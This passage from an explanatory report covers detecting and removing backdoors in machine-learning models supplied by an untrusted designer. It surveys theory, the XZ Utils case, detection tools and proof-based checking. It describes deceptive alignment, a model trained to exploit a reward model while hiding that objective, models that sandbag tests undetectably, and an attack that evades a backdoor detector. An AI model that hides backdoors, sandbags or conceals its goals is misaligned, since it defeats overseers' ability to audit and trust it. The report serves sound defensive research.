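The theorems don't rule this out, because they compare only models. Even the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, which holds against a reviewer with unlimited computing power, doesn't cover one who has both the network and a trigger.

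### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which appeared at a theory conference in 2025, describe run-time detection as a game. It uses a fixed class of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain size that answer "hold" or "pay", and a small number ε. The attacker knows the defender's method. The game has four moves:

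1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows *x\**, chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the class. It must disagree with *f* about *x\**, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input, or *f\** with *x\**. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more random inputs, and must decide which of the two cases it is.

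A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose *f* before seeing it. Otherwise, the defender may be unable to tell the two cases apart. Suppose every page is equally likely, and each classifier in the class pays exactly one page and holds all the others. An attacker who knew *x\** from the start could let *f* be the classifier that pays only *x\**, and *f\** one that pays only some other random page. In both cases, the defender would see a classifier that pays one random page, together with an unrelated page that it holds, so no method could do better than guessing.

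If the attacker has to choose *f* first, *f* will almost certainly label the random page *x\** "hold". The backdoored classifier must therefore label *x\** "pay". The defender can reject any classifier that labels the page it came with "pay", since this practically never happens by chance.

### Defense with unlimited computation

Christiano and colleagues first place no limit on computation. Whether defense is possible then depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them 0 or 1, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

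Rules that pay every invoice up to some limit and hold the rest have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter a single $500 invoice, because a rule with a $600 limit pays it and a rule with a $400 limit holds it. They can't shatter a pair of invoices for $300 and $500, because no rule pays the larger one and holds the smaller. The VC dimension is 1,000,001 for rules that compare a weighted sum of the dots on a million-dot page with a threshold. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of weights.

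If the class has VC dimension *d*, the highest confidence any defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". Defense is therefore reliable exactly when ε is small compared with 1/*d*. When it isn't, the attacker can choose *d* inputs that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and label them by coin tosses. The backdoored function reverses the label of the trigger and keeps the rest. Its labels look just as random as the original ones, and it disagrees with the original on only one input in *d*.

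When ε is small enough, the defender can win by training new functions and taking a majority vote of their predictions on the input in question. To train each function, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the function under suspicion. The sample has at least an 80 percent chance of missing every input on which *f* and *f\** disagree. If it does, the new function's prediction is the same as if the original function had supplied the labels. The defender rejects if the majority vote differs from the answer of the function under suspicion.

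For *d* = 1,000 and ε = 10^−6, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. With a few thousand votes, the bound in the proof limits the defender's chance of losing to at most about 1.5 percent. For ε = 10^−4, the same bound exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller ε means that ordinary inputs activate the backdoor less often, which makes it harder to find by testing but easier to catch here.

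### Defense with limited computation

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask which classes a defender can protect efficiently, meaning in polynomial time and for every ε below some polynomially small bound.

One sufficient condition is that the class is efficiently learnable. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labeled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a function that is right on nearly all inputs. The defender can then use this faster algorithm to hold the same vote.

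A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in an idealized setting where everyone can look up entries in a huge random table. Christiano and colleagues use the table to define 2^*n* functions on inputs of *n* bits. No efficient algorithm can learn them, because a function's outputs on some inputs don't help predict its outputs on others. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function that nearly matches the original, and the defender wins without doing anything. This example is artificial, and finding a natural class with the same properties remains an open problem.

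Efficient defense is impossible for circuits of polynomial size if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The backdoored one contains a key punctured at the trigger and the wrong output for that input. No efficient defender can tell that the stored output is wrong, by much the same argument used for the payment agent's approval codes. Even given the trigger, the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computation would win easily, because the two functions disagree on just one input in 2^*n*.

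A neural network can imitate any such circuit, so no efficient run-time detector works for all networks. Similarly, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient external filter, meaning one that doesn't look inside the model, can reliably block harmful prompts or answers for every language model.

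### Decision trees

Small decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which contains the tree's answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the bits the tree checks on the given input and reject the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−60. If the original tree and the backdoored tree disagree about the trigger, they also disagree about every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees. If the two paths contain *k* questions in total, these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−*k* of all inputs. So *k* must be at least 60, and one of the paths must have at least 30 questions. A random input has at most a 2^−30 chance of reaching any particular leaf that deep.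 The original tree has at most 1,000 leaves, so the input's path through it is that long with probability at most about one in a million. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can reject any input that needs 30 or more questions.

This takes no longer than using the tree once, so it is faster than any method that has to learn the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it looks at how the function reached its answer.

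Extending the idea to formulas built from logical ANDs and ORs is difficult. A defender might look for inputs that give some gate a rare combination of values, but Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives each combination at least one time in eight. A more direct way of writing the same formula contains a part that is true on the trigger and almost never otherwise, so a defender might have to rewrite a formula before checking it.

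### When the trigger isn't random

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it detects clues that training is over. In that case, the trigger is an input containing such clues, and ordinary training produces the flawed model rather than a human attacker.

The Alignment Research Center doubts, in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, that voting would work against a deceptive model. Voting works against backdoors because small random samples are likely to miss a random trigger, but a model that chooses when to misbehave doesn't have to wait for a random input. If training produced a deceptive model once, the defender's new models could also turn out deceptive. The center is more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which might spot the part of the model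 that works out whether training is over, but it has few examples of them.

The payment company's problem is related, but the game's guarantees don't cover it because a designer can choose the classifier and the trigger together. The company does have one advantage over the defender in the game. It has a standard for the right answer, since a clerk can examine a suspicious page and decide whether to pay it.

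The Alignment Research Center also suggests using information about how the model was trained. In the circuit construction, anyone with the original key could compute the correct output for every input and would notice the trigger immediately. Training records might similarly help a defender find a trigger hidden in the finished weights. But if the designer is hostile, the company has to verify those records too, for example by repeating the training.

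### Further training

The company could also try to remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. It could train the classifier a little more on the company's own invoices, hoping to disrupt anything hidden. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the classifier's errors.

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training with gradient descent usually doesn't remove their signature backdoor. The signature check always fails on ordinary pages, even after tiny changes to its weights. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the check in place.

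Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a designer can protect an entire network in this way. The designer makes three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so gradient descent never changes anything. The new network computes the same function with one more layer and about three times the size. A company that tried to train it would soon notice that it never improved. A frozen signature check inside an otherwise trainable network would be much harder to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

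### Smoothing the input

The same paper analyzes smoothing, which changes how the company uses the classifier but not its weights. To score a page, the company makes many copies, adds random noise to the dots in each, and averages the classifier's scores. Two pages that differ only slightly have very similar noisy copies, so their averages are similar. This holds for any classifier, even a malicious one, and the number of copies needed doesn't grow with the size of the page.

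Smoothing keeps the classifier accurate only if pages that look nearly the same mostly have the same right answer. This is doubtful for invoices, since a different digit in the account number changes few dots but may turn "pay" into "hold". The company can at least measure the loss of accuracy on its own invoices.

The main difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, gives a formula that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If a share *p* of the noisy copies get the answer "hold", the majority answer stays "hold" for every page within distance

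*R* = σΦ^−1(*p*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. For *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 2.33σ. The signature backdoor changes up to 513 dots, which moves the page by a distance of up to √513, or about 22.6. To cover this, σ would have to be almost 10, when black and white differ by only 1. The print would be very hard to read.

Far less noise disables the simplest signature backdoor, because one wrong dot invalidates the signature. If the noise flips one dot in a hundred, a 512-dot signature survives in only 0.6 percent of the copies. But a designer who expects the noise can make the trigger resist it with an error-correcting code. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore stress that smoothing protects the company only if it knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input. In the worst case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor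 also makes the classifier useless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that smoothing relies on the classifier being right about most pages near the one in question. A designer who wants a particular page approved can make the classifier wrong about all the pages near it as well. Ordinary invoices will hardly ever be among those pages, so the classifier's measured accuracy stays the same.

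### Asking about random inputs instead

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proposes a different way to remove a backdoor, based on 1980s work on self-correcting programs. The paper uses Or Zamir's analogy of people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

Vafa illustrates the method with a calculator that has occasional bugs. To add 595 and 1,431, the user picks a random number *r* and has the calculator work out (595 + *r*) + (1,431 − *r*). The user repeats this with other values of *r* and takes the most common result. If the bugs are rare and scattered at random, most attempts avoid them. The user can then get the right sum without finding the bugs, even if the calculator always gets 595 + 1,431 wrong.

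A similar method works for some learned models. Suppose the company wants a risk score for each invoice, and the correct score is a weighted sum of 100 numbers plus a constant. The oracle's model is accurate on nearly all inputs but may give a false score for one invoice, *x\**. The company draws a random line through *x\**, runs the model on two other points on the line, and extrapolates linearly from their scores to get a score for *x\**. It chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, on which the model is very likely right. It then repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the extrapolated scores.

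The company needs no new labeled examples, and the number of questions doesn't depend on how many numbers describe an invoice. But extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 numbers per invoice, the guarantee requires the model's ordinary errors to be 2,000 times smaller than the error the company will accept. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this magnification considerably when the true scores contain only harmless random noise. They also extend the method to polynomials, but the penalty grows quickly with the degree.

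Their other main result produces a complete clean model for functions of many bits that are close to "Fourier-heavy". Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of ones in some group of bits is odd or even. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

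The company queries the oracle's model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates the weights from its own labeled examples. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the designer can't influence the result by choosing one accurate model over another. For some of these functions, this method is faster than any known way of learning them from examples alone.

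However, the accuracy requirement is strict. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For a decision tree that applies up to ten tests to each input, τ can be as small as 1/512, in which case the oracle's model can be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

These guarantees fit a thief who picks the invoice better than the random-trigger game does, because they hold for every input. They assume only that the oracle's model is accurate, which the company can test. But they require the task to have a known structure, and every theorem in the paper also assumes uniformly random inputs. Scanned invoices don't meet that assumption, since a page of uniformly random pixels would be visual noise. Some assumption about the task is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the correct answers follow no pattern, cleaning a model takes about as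 many examples as learning from scratch.

### What the company has to supply

A reviewer who has only the delivered design can use few of these methods. Voting needs ordinary pages, which the company has to collect itself. If the oracle provided them, it could include some with the trigger, and the new classifiers might learn to respond to it too.

Run-time detection also has to continue for as long as the agent is in use. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of a thousand invoices a day, clerks have to check ten more invoices daily, which is little extra work. Run-time detection would be much less practical for an agent that has to act within milliseconds, or one whose decisions nobody can easily check.

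To remove a backdoor, the company needs to know either how large a change the trigger makes or what kind of function gives the right answers. If it knows the kind of function, it may not need the oracle's model. For example, a company that knows its risk score is a weighted sum of 100 numbers could probably work out the weights from a few hundred of its own invoices.

The company has more influence before it receives a design, because it can ask for a type of model it knows how to defend. For example, it could ask for a small decision tree that uses a few dozen yes-or-no facts about each invoice. The theorem about trees assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which wouldn't be true of these facts, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks work more widely. The tree might make more mistakes than a large network, but a clerk could read the few questions that led to each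 payment's approval.

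## How often planted flaws are found in practice

The backdoor theorems describe the best a designer could do at hiding a flaw. People who plant flaws usually hide them less well, and reviewers find some of them. How many flaws they find depends on the information and tools they have, and on whether the person who planted the flaw knew how the reviewers would search.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the lead maintainer to share control. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 put a backdoor into version 5.6.0. The backdoor altered the remote login software on affected machines so that whoever held a certain private key could run commands there.

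A programmer who read the project's public source code would have seen almost nothing wrong. The malicious code was hidden in two compressed files that looked like test data, which a compression program needs plenty of. Jia Tan left the instructions for extracting it out of the public code and added them to a build script in the separate archives that Linux distributors download and compile. Reproducible builds would not have helped, because everyone who compiled the same archive would have got the same backdoor. Comparing the archive with the public code would have revealed the added lines, but release archives often contain extra generated files, so a difference alone was not suspicious.

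Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ backdoor by accident in March 2024. Logins on a development version of Debian were taking about half a second longer than normal, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund traced both problems to XZ. Another group had also discovered Thompson's altered compiler through a side effect, when they noticed that it kept growing. Ordinary login tests would have missed the XZ backdoor because only someone with the private key could activate it. But once people knew where to look, they could work out what it did from the code.

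This case doesn't provide a detection rate. Only discovered backdoors are on record, so nobody knows how many similar ones are still in use.

### Short programs that mislead

Jia Tan hid the code from readers, but a designer can also mislead readers who see all of it. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005, had to write short, readable programs that looked innocent but did something malicious. The 2008 task was to write a program that blacks out part of an image but lets someone recover that part later.

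John Meacham's winning entry used an image format that stores each dot's brightness as ordinary digits. The program replaced every digit in the blacked-out area with a zero. A bright dot with the value 255 became 000, while a dark dot with the value 0 stayed 0. Both appear black on a screen, but the number of zeros still shows which dots were bright, which is enough to read black print on white paper.

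A reviewer could explain every line of this program, so a rule against unexplained code would not exclude it. Spotting the flaw also requires thinking about the file format. A reviewer of the payment agent's lookup would similarly need to know how the bank's software reads an account number, such as whether it ignores leading zeros. The contest doesn't measure how often reviewers are fooled, because the judges knew that every entry had a flaw and rewarded the best disguises.

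Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. An AI model trained to criticize code caught about 85 percent of the inserted bugs, while paid human reviewers caught about 25 percent. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. A company might accept this if it can tolerate false rejections.

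AI reviewers have improved a great deal since 2024, but so have the AI systems that might write the flaws. The contractors also weren't trying to get money out of anyone.

### Auditing games

Researchers have run similar tests on language models as games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and others try to find it. For one such game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. For example, the grader supposedly scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. The model also learned not to reveal this objective.

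Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few recognizable features. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, and it did not find the objective.

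Four teams provide only weak evidence about how often planted flaws are found, but the difference in their access is informative. The training data included documents describing the grader's supposed preferences, so the successful teams had something close to a written account of the flaw. A company that receives finished weights from an oracle has no such account unless the oracle provides one, and a hostile oracle could provide a false one.

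Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this dependence on training data in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. AI agents with this tool did better than agents with other tools on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and some of the agents with this tool succeeded without seeing the training data.

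Planted flaws are not always found. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably, even with access to the models' internals. The underperforming models imitated a weaker model well enough that their answers looked like genuine failures.

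### Detection programs

Checking models one at a time is slow, so other researchers have built programs that scan for backdoors automatically, with success rates that can be very high for the common kinds. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested one such program on 4,850 backdoored image classifiers and 426 clean ones. The program caught 99.03 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine of the clean ones (2.11 percent). Each check took about 13 milliseconds.

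The program uses only the last part of the classifier, the head, which turns the network's internal summary of an image into an answer. It feeds random numbers into the head and measures how strongly each possible answer responds. Training a backdoor tends to enlarge the range of internal summaries that lead to the attacker's chosen answer, so this answer responds unusually strongly to random numbers.

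Older detectors did much worse on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. Seven of them caught between 7 and 88 percent of the backdoors, and the one that caught 88 percent also flagged 59 percent of the clean models. One of the seven is designed for triggers that are a small patch on the image. It found every backdoor in a set of simple digit classifiers, but only about half of those in three sets with more varied attacks.

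The new program also works best when the attacker doesn't know about it. Yu and colleagues tried an attack that trains a clean classifier first, freezes its head, and then trains the backdoor into the rest of the network. Detection fell to 10.7 percent on one set of images and 5 percent on another, while the classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Moving the test to an earlier part of the network brought detection back to about 90 percent, but the attack was not designed to evade the test there.

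The company can choose its tests after the oracle delivers the classifier, just as it can choose the second compiler for diverse double-compiling. This gives it an advantage only if the oracle could not have predicted the tests and tried them in private.

Results for language models are similar. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, describes a detector, BAIT, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the alternatives. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In these tests, a trigger phrase or pair of phrases made the model produce a fixed sentence, which the detector tried to reconstruct. A backdoored payment agent might only have to answer "pay", which it also does hundreds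 of times a day in normal use, so there would be no unusual sentence to reconstruct.

Another scanner has the suspect model write freely and looks for traces of the trigger, since models tend to memorize phrases that their training repeats. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this idea on a backdoor whose trigger is a theme, obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter's, so there was no fixed phrase to memorize. Of 512 texts that the model wrote, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

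Planted flaws are easier to find when there is a clean version to compare against. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of retrained language models with those of the originals, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can recognize the unusual weights left when someone inserts a backdoor by editing a few neurons. But an oracle that trains a classifier from scratch need not leave the company a clean original, and the provably undetectable backdoors leave no unusual weights that an efficient reviewer could recognize.

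### Whether trained networks are obfuscated

With these tools, researchers can clearly learn more from a network's weights than from queries, so ordinary training does not hide a network's workings as well as cryptographic obfuscation does. A reviewer also needs to know whether anyone can understand enough of a network to rule out a hidden behavior.

For several years most researchers were pessimistic about reading networks neuron by neuron. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to separate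 the concepts.

Work published in 2026 has weakened this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than explanations built from learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control one of the behaviors tested. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls these estimates preliminary and notes that they depend on what counts as one job.

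Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on a related model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also found some neurons that combine unrelated functions.

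In November, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it respond. For example, one neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Neurons do respond to unrelated inputs, as earlier work observed, but this result suggests that the observation matters less than people thought.

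Other researchers are skeptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. That figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, because someone can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

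The second task is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

Even by Cammarata's figures, a designer would have many places to hide a backdoor. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles are unexplained, there are between 65,000 and 130,000 unexplained poles, and a backdoor may need only a few. A neuron with a good description could also be part of a backdoor, because the descriptions come from ordinary text and would not reflect the neuron's response to a trigger that never occurs there.

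Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study strong but useless connections between neurons, which can arise because a network has limited room to carry information between its parts. Some of these connections link parts that are never active together on ordinary text. A connection used only when a trigger is present could look the same to a reviewer, who would have to work out which of many apparently idle connections had a purpose.

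Reading is more useful once a reviewer has a suspicion to check. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew a backdoor's trigger could pick out the internal features that responded to it almost perfectly. Some of those features detected the trigger without controlling what the model did next, so finding them was not enough to disable the backdoor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward this kind of work, monitoring models and investigating specific incidents, and away from trying to understand whole networks. Lindsey gives urgent safety needs as the main reason and doesn't conclude that full understanding is impossible.

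### Stronger designers

Nearly all the flaws in these studies were planted by people or with methods that people had published, so a reviewer's success at finding them places no limit on what a more capable designer could hide. One fairly simple change, which the detector's own inventors thought of, caused the drop from 99 percent to 5 percent in the study by Yu and colleagues. The company could get a better estimate by asking the strongest AI systems available to plant flaws in payment agents and measuring how many its reviewers caught, though this would not cover an oracle more capable than those systems.

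The failures don't show that reading is useless. The team that couldn't identify the underperforming models had limited time and the tools of 2025, and might have succeeded with better tools. Reading can also restrict a designer even when it misses the flaw. Jia Tan kept the extraction instructions out of the public code, where other programmers might have noticed them, and needed a complicated mechanism to get the backdoor into the login software. That mechanism slowed logins, which led Freund to find the backdoor.

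## Designs submitted with machine-checkable proofs

In every method so far, the company's reviewers have had to discover whether a design is safe. The company could instead require the designer to prove it, accepting a payment agent only if it came with a formal proof that the agent never pays an account outside the approved list. The reviewers would then only have to check the proof, and it wouldn't matter who wrote it or why.

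A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise logical language. Each statement must either be an axiom, which is accepted in advance, or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small program that checks this line by line. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. It can check proofs from almost any part of mathematics, and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

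Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. There are 2^1000 texts of 1,000 bits, and hardly any of them are proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting the problem greatly shortens the search. If a proof consists of two independent 500-bit parts, a search has to cover only 2^500 + 2^500 texts. The checker's work stays the same no matter who does the search or how long it takes.

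### Which facts have short proofs

Complexity theory precisely distinguishes finding an answer from checking it. Every "yes" answer to a question in NP has a certificate, a short text that lets a fast checker confirm the answer, and so does every "no" answer to a question in coNP.

Suppose the agent handles every invoice within a fixed time limit. Deciding whether some *n*-bit invoice makes it pay an unlisted account is then in NP, because the invoice is a certificate that can be checked by running the agent on it. The complementary problem, deciding whether the agent is safe on every *n*-bit invoice, is in coNP. A list of successful runs on all 2^*n* invoices would prove the agent safe, but the list grows exponentially with *n*.

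If every safe agent had a short proof that a fast checker could confirm, NP would equal coNP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that they differ would also show that P differs from NP. That problem was still open in late November 2026, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt to settle it with a fleet of AI agents.

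If NP and coNP differ, some safe agents have no short proof of safety, but those need not include any agent that somebody would want. A good programmer usually has a reason for thinking that a program works, and a formal proof is that reason written out in full. A designer who can't give a reason of manageable length is asking the company to trust the agent without a reason it can check.

### Questioning the prover

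In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, a more powerful kind of proof in which the checker asks the prover questions. The prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The checker has limited time but can use random numbers that the prover can't predict. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince the checker. If it is false, every prover must fail except with a small probability, which the checker can reduce by repeating the procedure.

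Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with limited memory but unlimited time. It includes the question of whether an agent is safe on all invoices of *n* bits, because a computer can try them one after another and reuse the same memory. A prover with unlimited computing power could therefore convince a checker with limited computing power that no invoice causes harm, even if no short written proof exists.

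The main idea is to turn a claim about every input into a claim about a polynomial. Suppose an input has two bits, *x* and *y*, and the agent misbehaves only when both are 1. The polynomial *xy* equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other three, so its sum over all four inputs is the number of bad inputs. The true count is 1, but a dishonest prover claims it is 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, say 1,009.

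1. The checker asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a polynomial in *x*. The true answer is *x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The prover has to send something else, such as the constant 0.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 37. The prover is now committed to the claim that the sum over *y* is 0 there, when it is really 37.
3. The checker asks for the polynomial in *y*. The true answer is 37*y*, which doesn't fit the claim, so the prover lies again and sends 0.
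4. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 5, and works out *xy* without help. The result is 185 and not 0, so it rejects.

Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at one point at most, so the prover has at most a 1 in 1,009 chance of avoiding detection in each round. For a real agent, the polynomial has one variable for each input bit and each intermediate result. The number of rounds grows with the number of variables, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input bits.

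But the honest prover still has to add up exponentially many terms. The theorem establishes what a limited checker could be convinced of, but it doesn't supply a prover that can do the convincing. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post that proposes using interactive proofs with an untrusted oracle, acknowledges that the prover's workload might make the plan useless.

The post's main suggestion is to let only the checker's verdict leave the machine that runs the oracle. Nobody reads the proof, so its text can't manipulate anyone. To get a whole design, people would ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest designs that meet the specification. They could assemble it from the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether any valid design of a certain length starts with a 1. A "yes" has an ordinary certificate, and an interactive proof can confirm a "no".

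Only one design fits that description, so the oracle could not search the acceptable designs for one with a flaw that the specification misses. It could still influence what people ask next by refusing to answer some questions, which is a potentially fatal problem according to the post.

Shamir's theorem also assumes that the computation doesn't consult anything outside itself. A requirement such as "a clerk would approve this payment" breaks that assumption. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proves that a single untrusted prover can still convince a checker if the result stays the same when a small share of the outside answers are wrong, or if the outside answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A statistic based on thousands of clerks' decisions might meet the first condition, but a verdict on a single invoice that depends on one clerk would not.

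### Proof-carrying code

Ordinary written proofs are already practical for small programs. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed a method called proof-carrying code, which lets a computer run a program from a stranger without trusting the stranger. It has four parts:

- The safety policy is a formal statement of what programs may do. The user of the program writes and publishes it.
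- The verification condition is a logical formula that the user's own tool computes from the program and the policy. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
- The proof shows that the verification condition is true. The program's author supplies it.
- The proof checker runs on the user's machine.

Necula and Lee attached machine-checkable safety proofs to packet filters, small programs that sort incoming network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. They wrote the filters directly in machine code. Each proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then needed no checks while running, and they were faster than filters made safe in other ways.

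The Linux verifier for eBPF programs has a harder job because it must find the safety argument itself. For the safe program with two records in an 800-byte space, the verifier missed the simple step *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, which a proof could have supplied.

The payment agent's control program can use the same method. Suppose the approved list has *n* entries, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, and the program looks up an account like this:

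```
i = 0
found = false
while i < n:
    if list[i] == account: found = true
    i = i + 1
if found: pay(account)
```

The company's policy has two rules. Whenever the program reaches a "pay" instruction, the account must be on the list, and the program may never read outside the list or change it.

The loop runs *n* times, and the proof has to work for every *n*, so it can't go through the passes one by one. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. The designer supplies this one:

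0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, and if *found* is true, then *account* = *list*[*j*] for some *j* with 0 ≤ *j* < *i*.

The company's tool turns the program, the policy and the invariant into a verification condition with three parts:

1. The invariant holds at the start. Here *i* is 0 and *found* is false, so there is nothing more to show.
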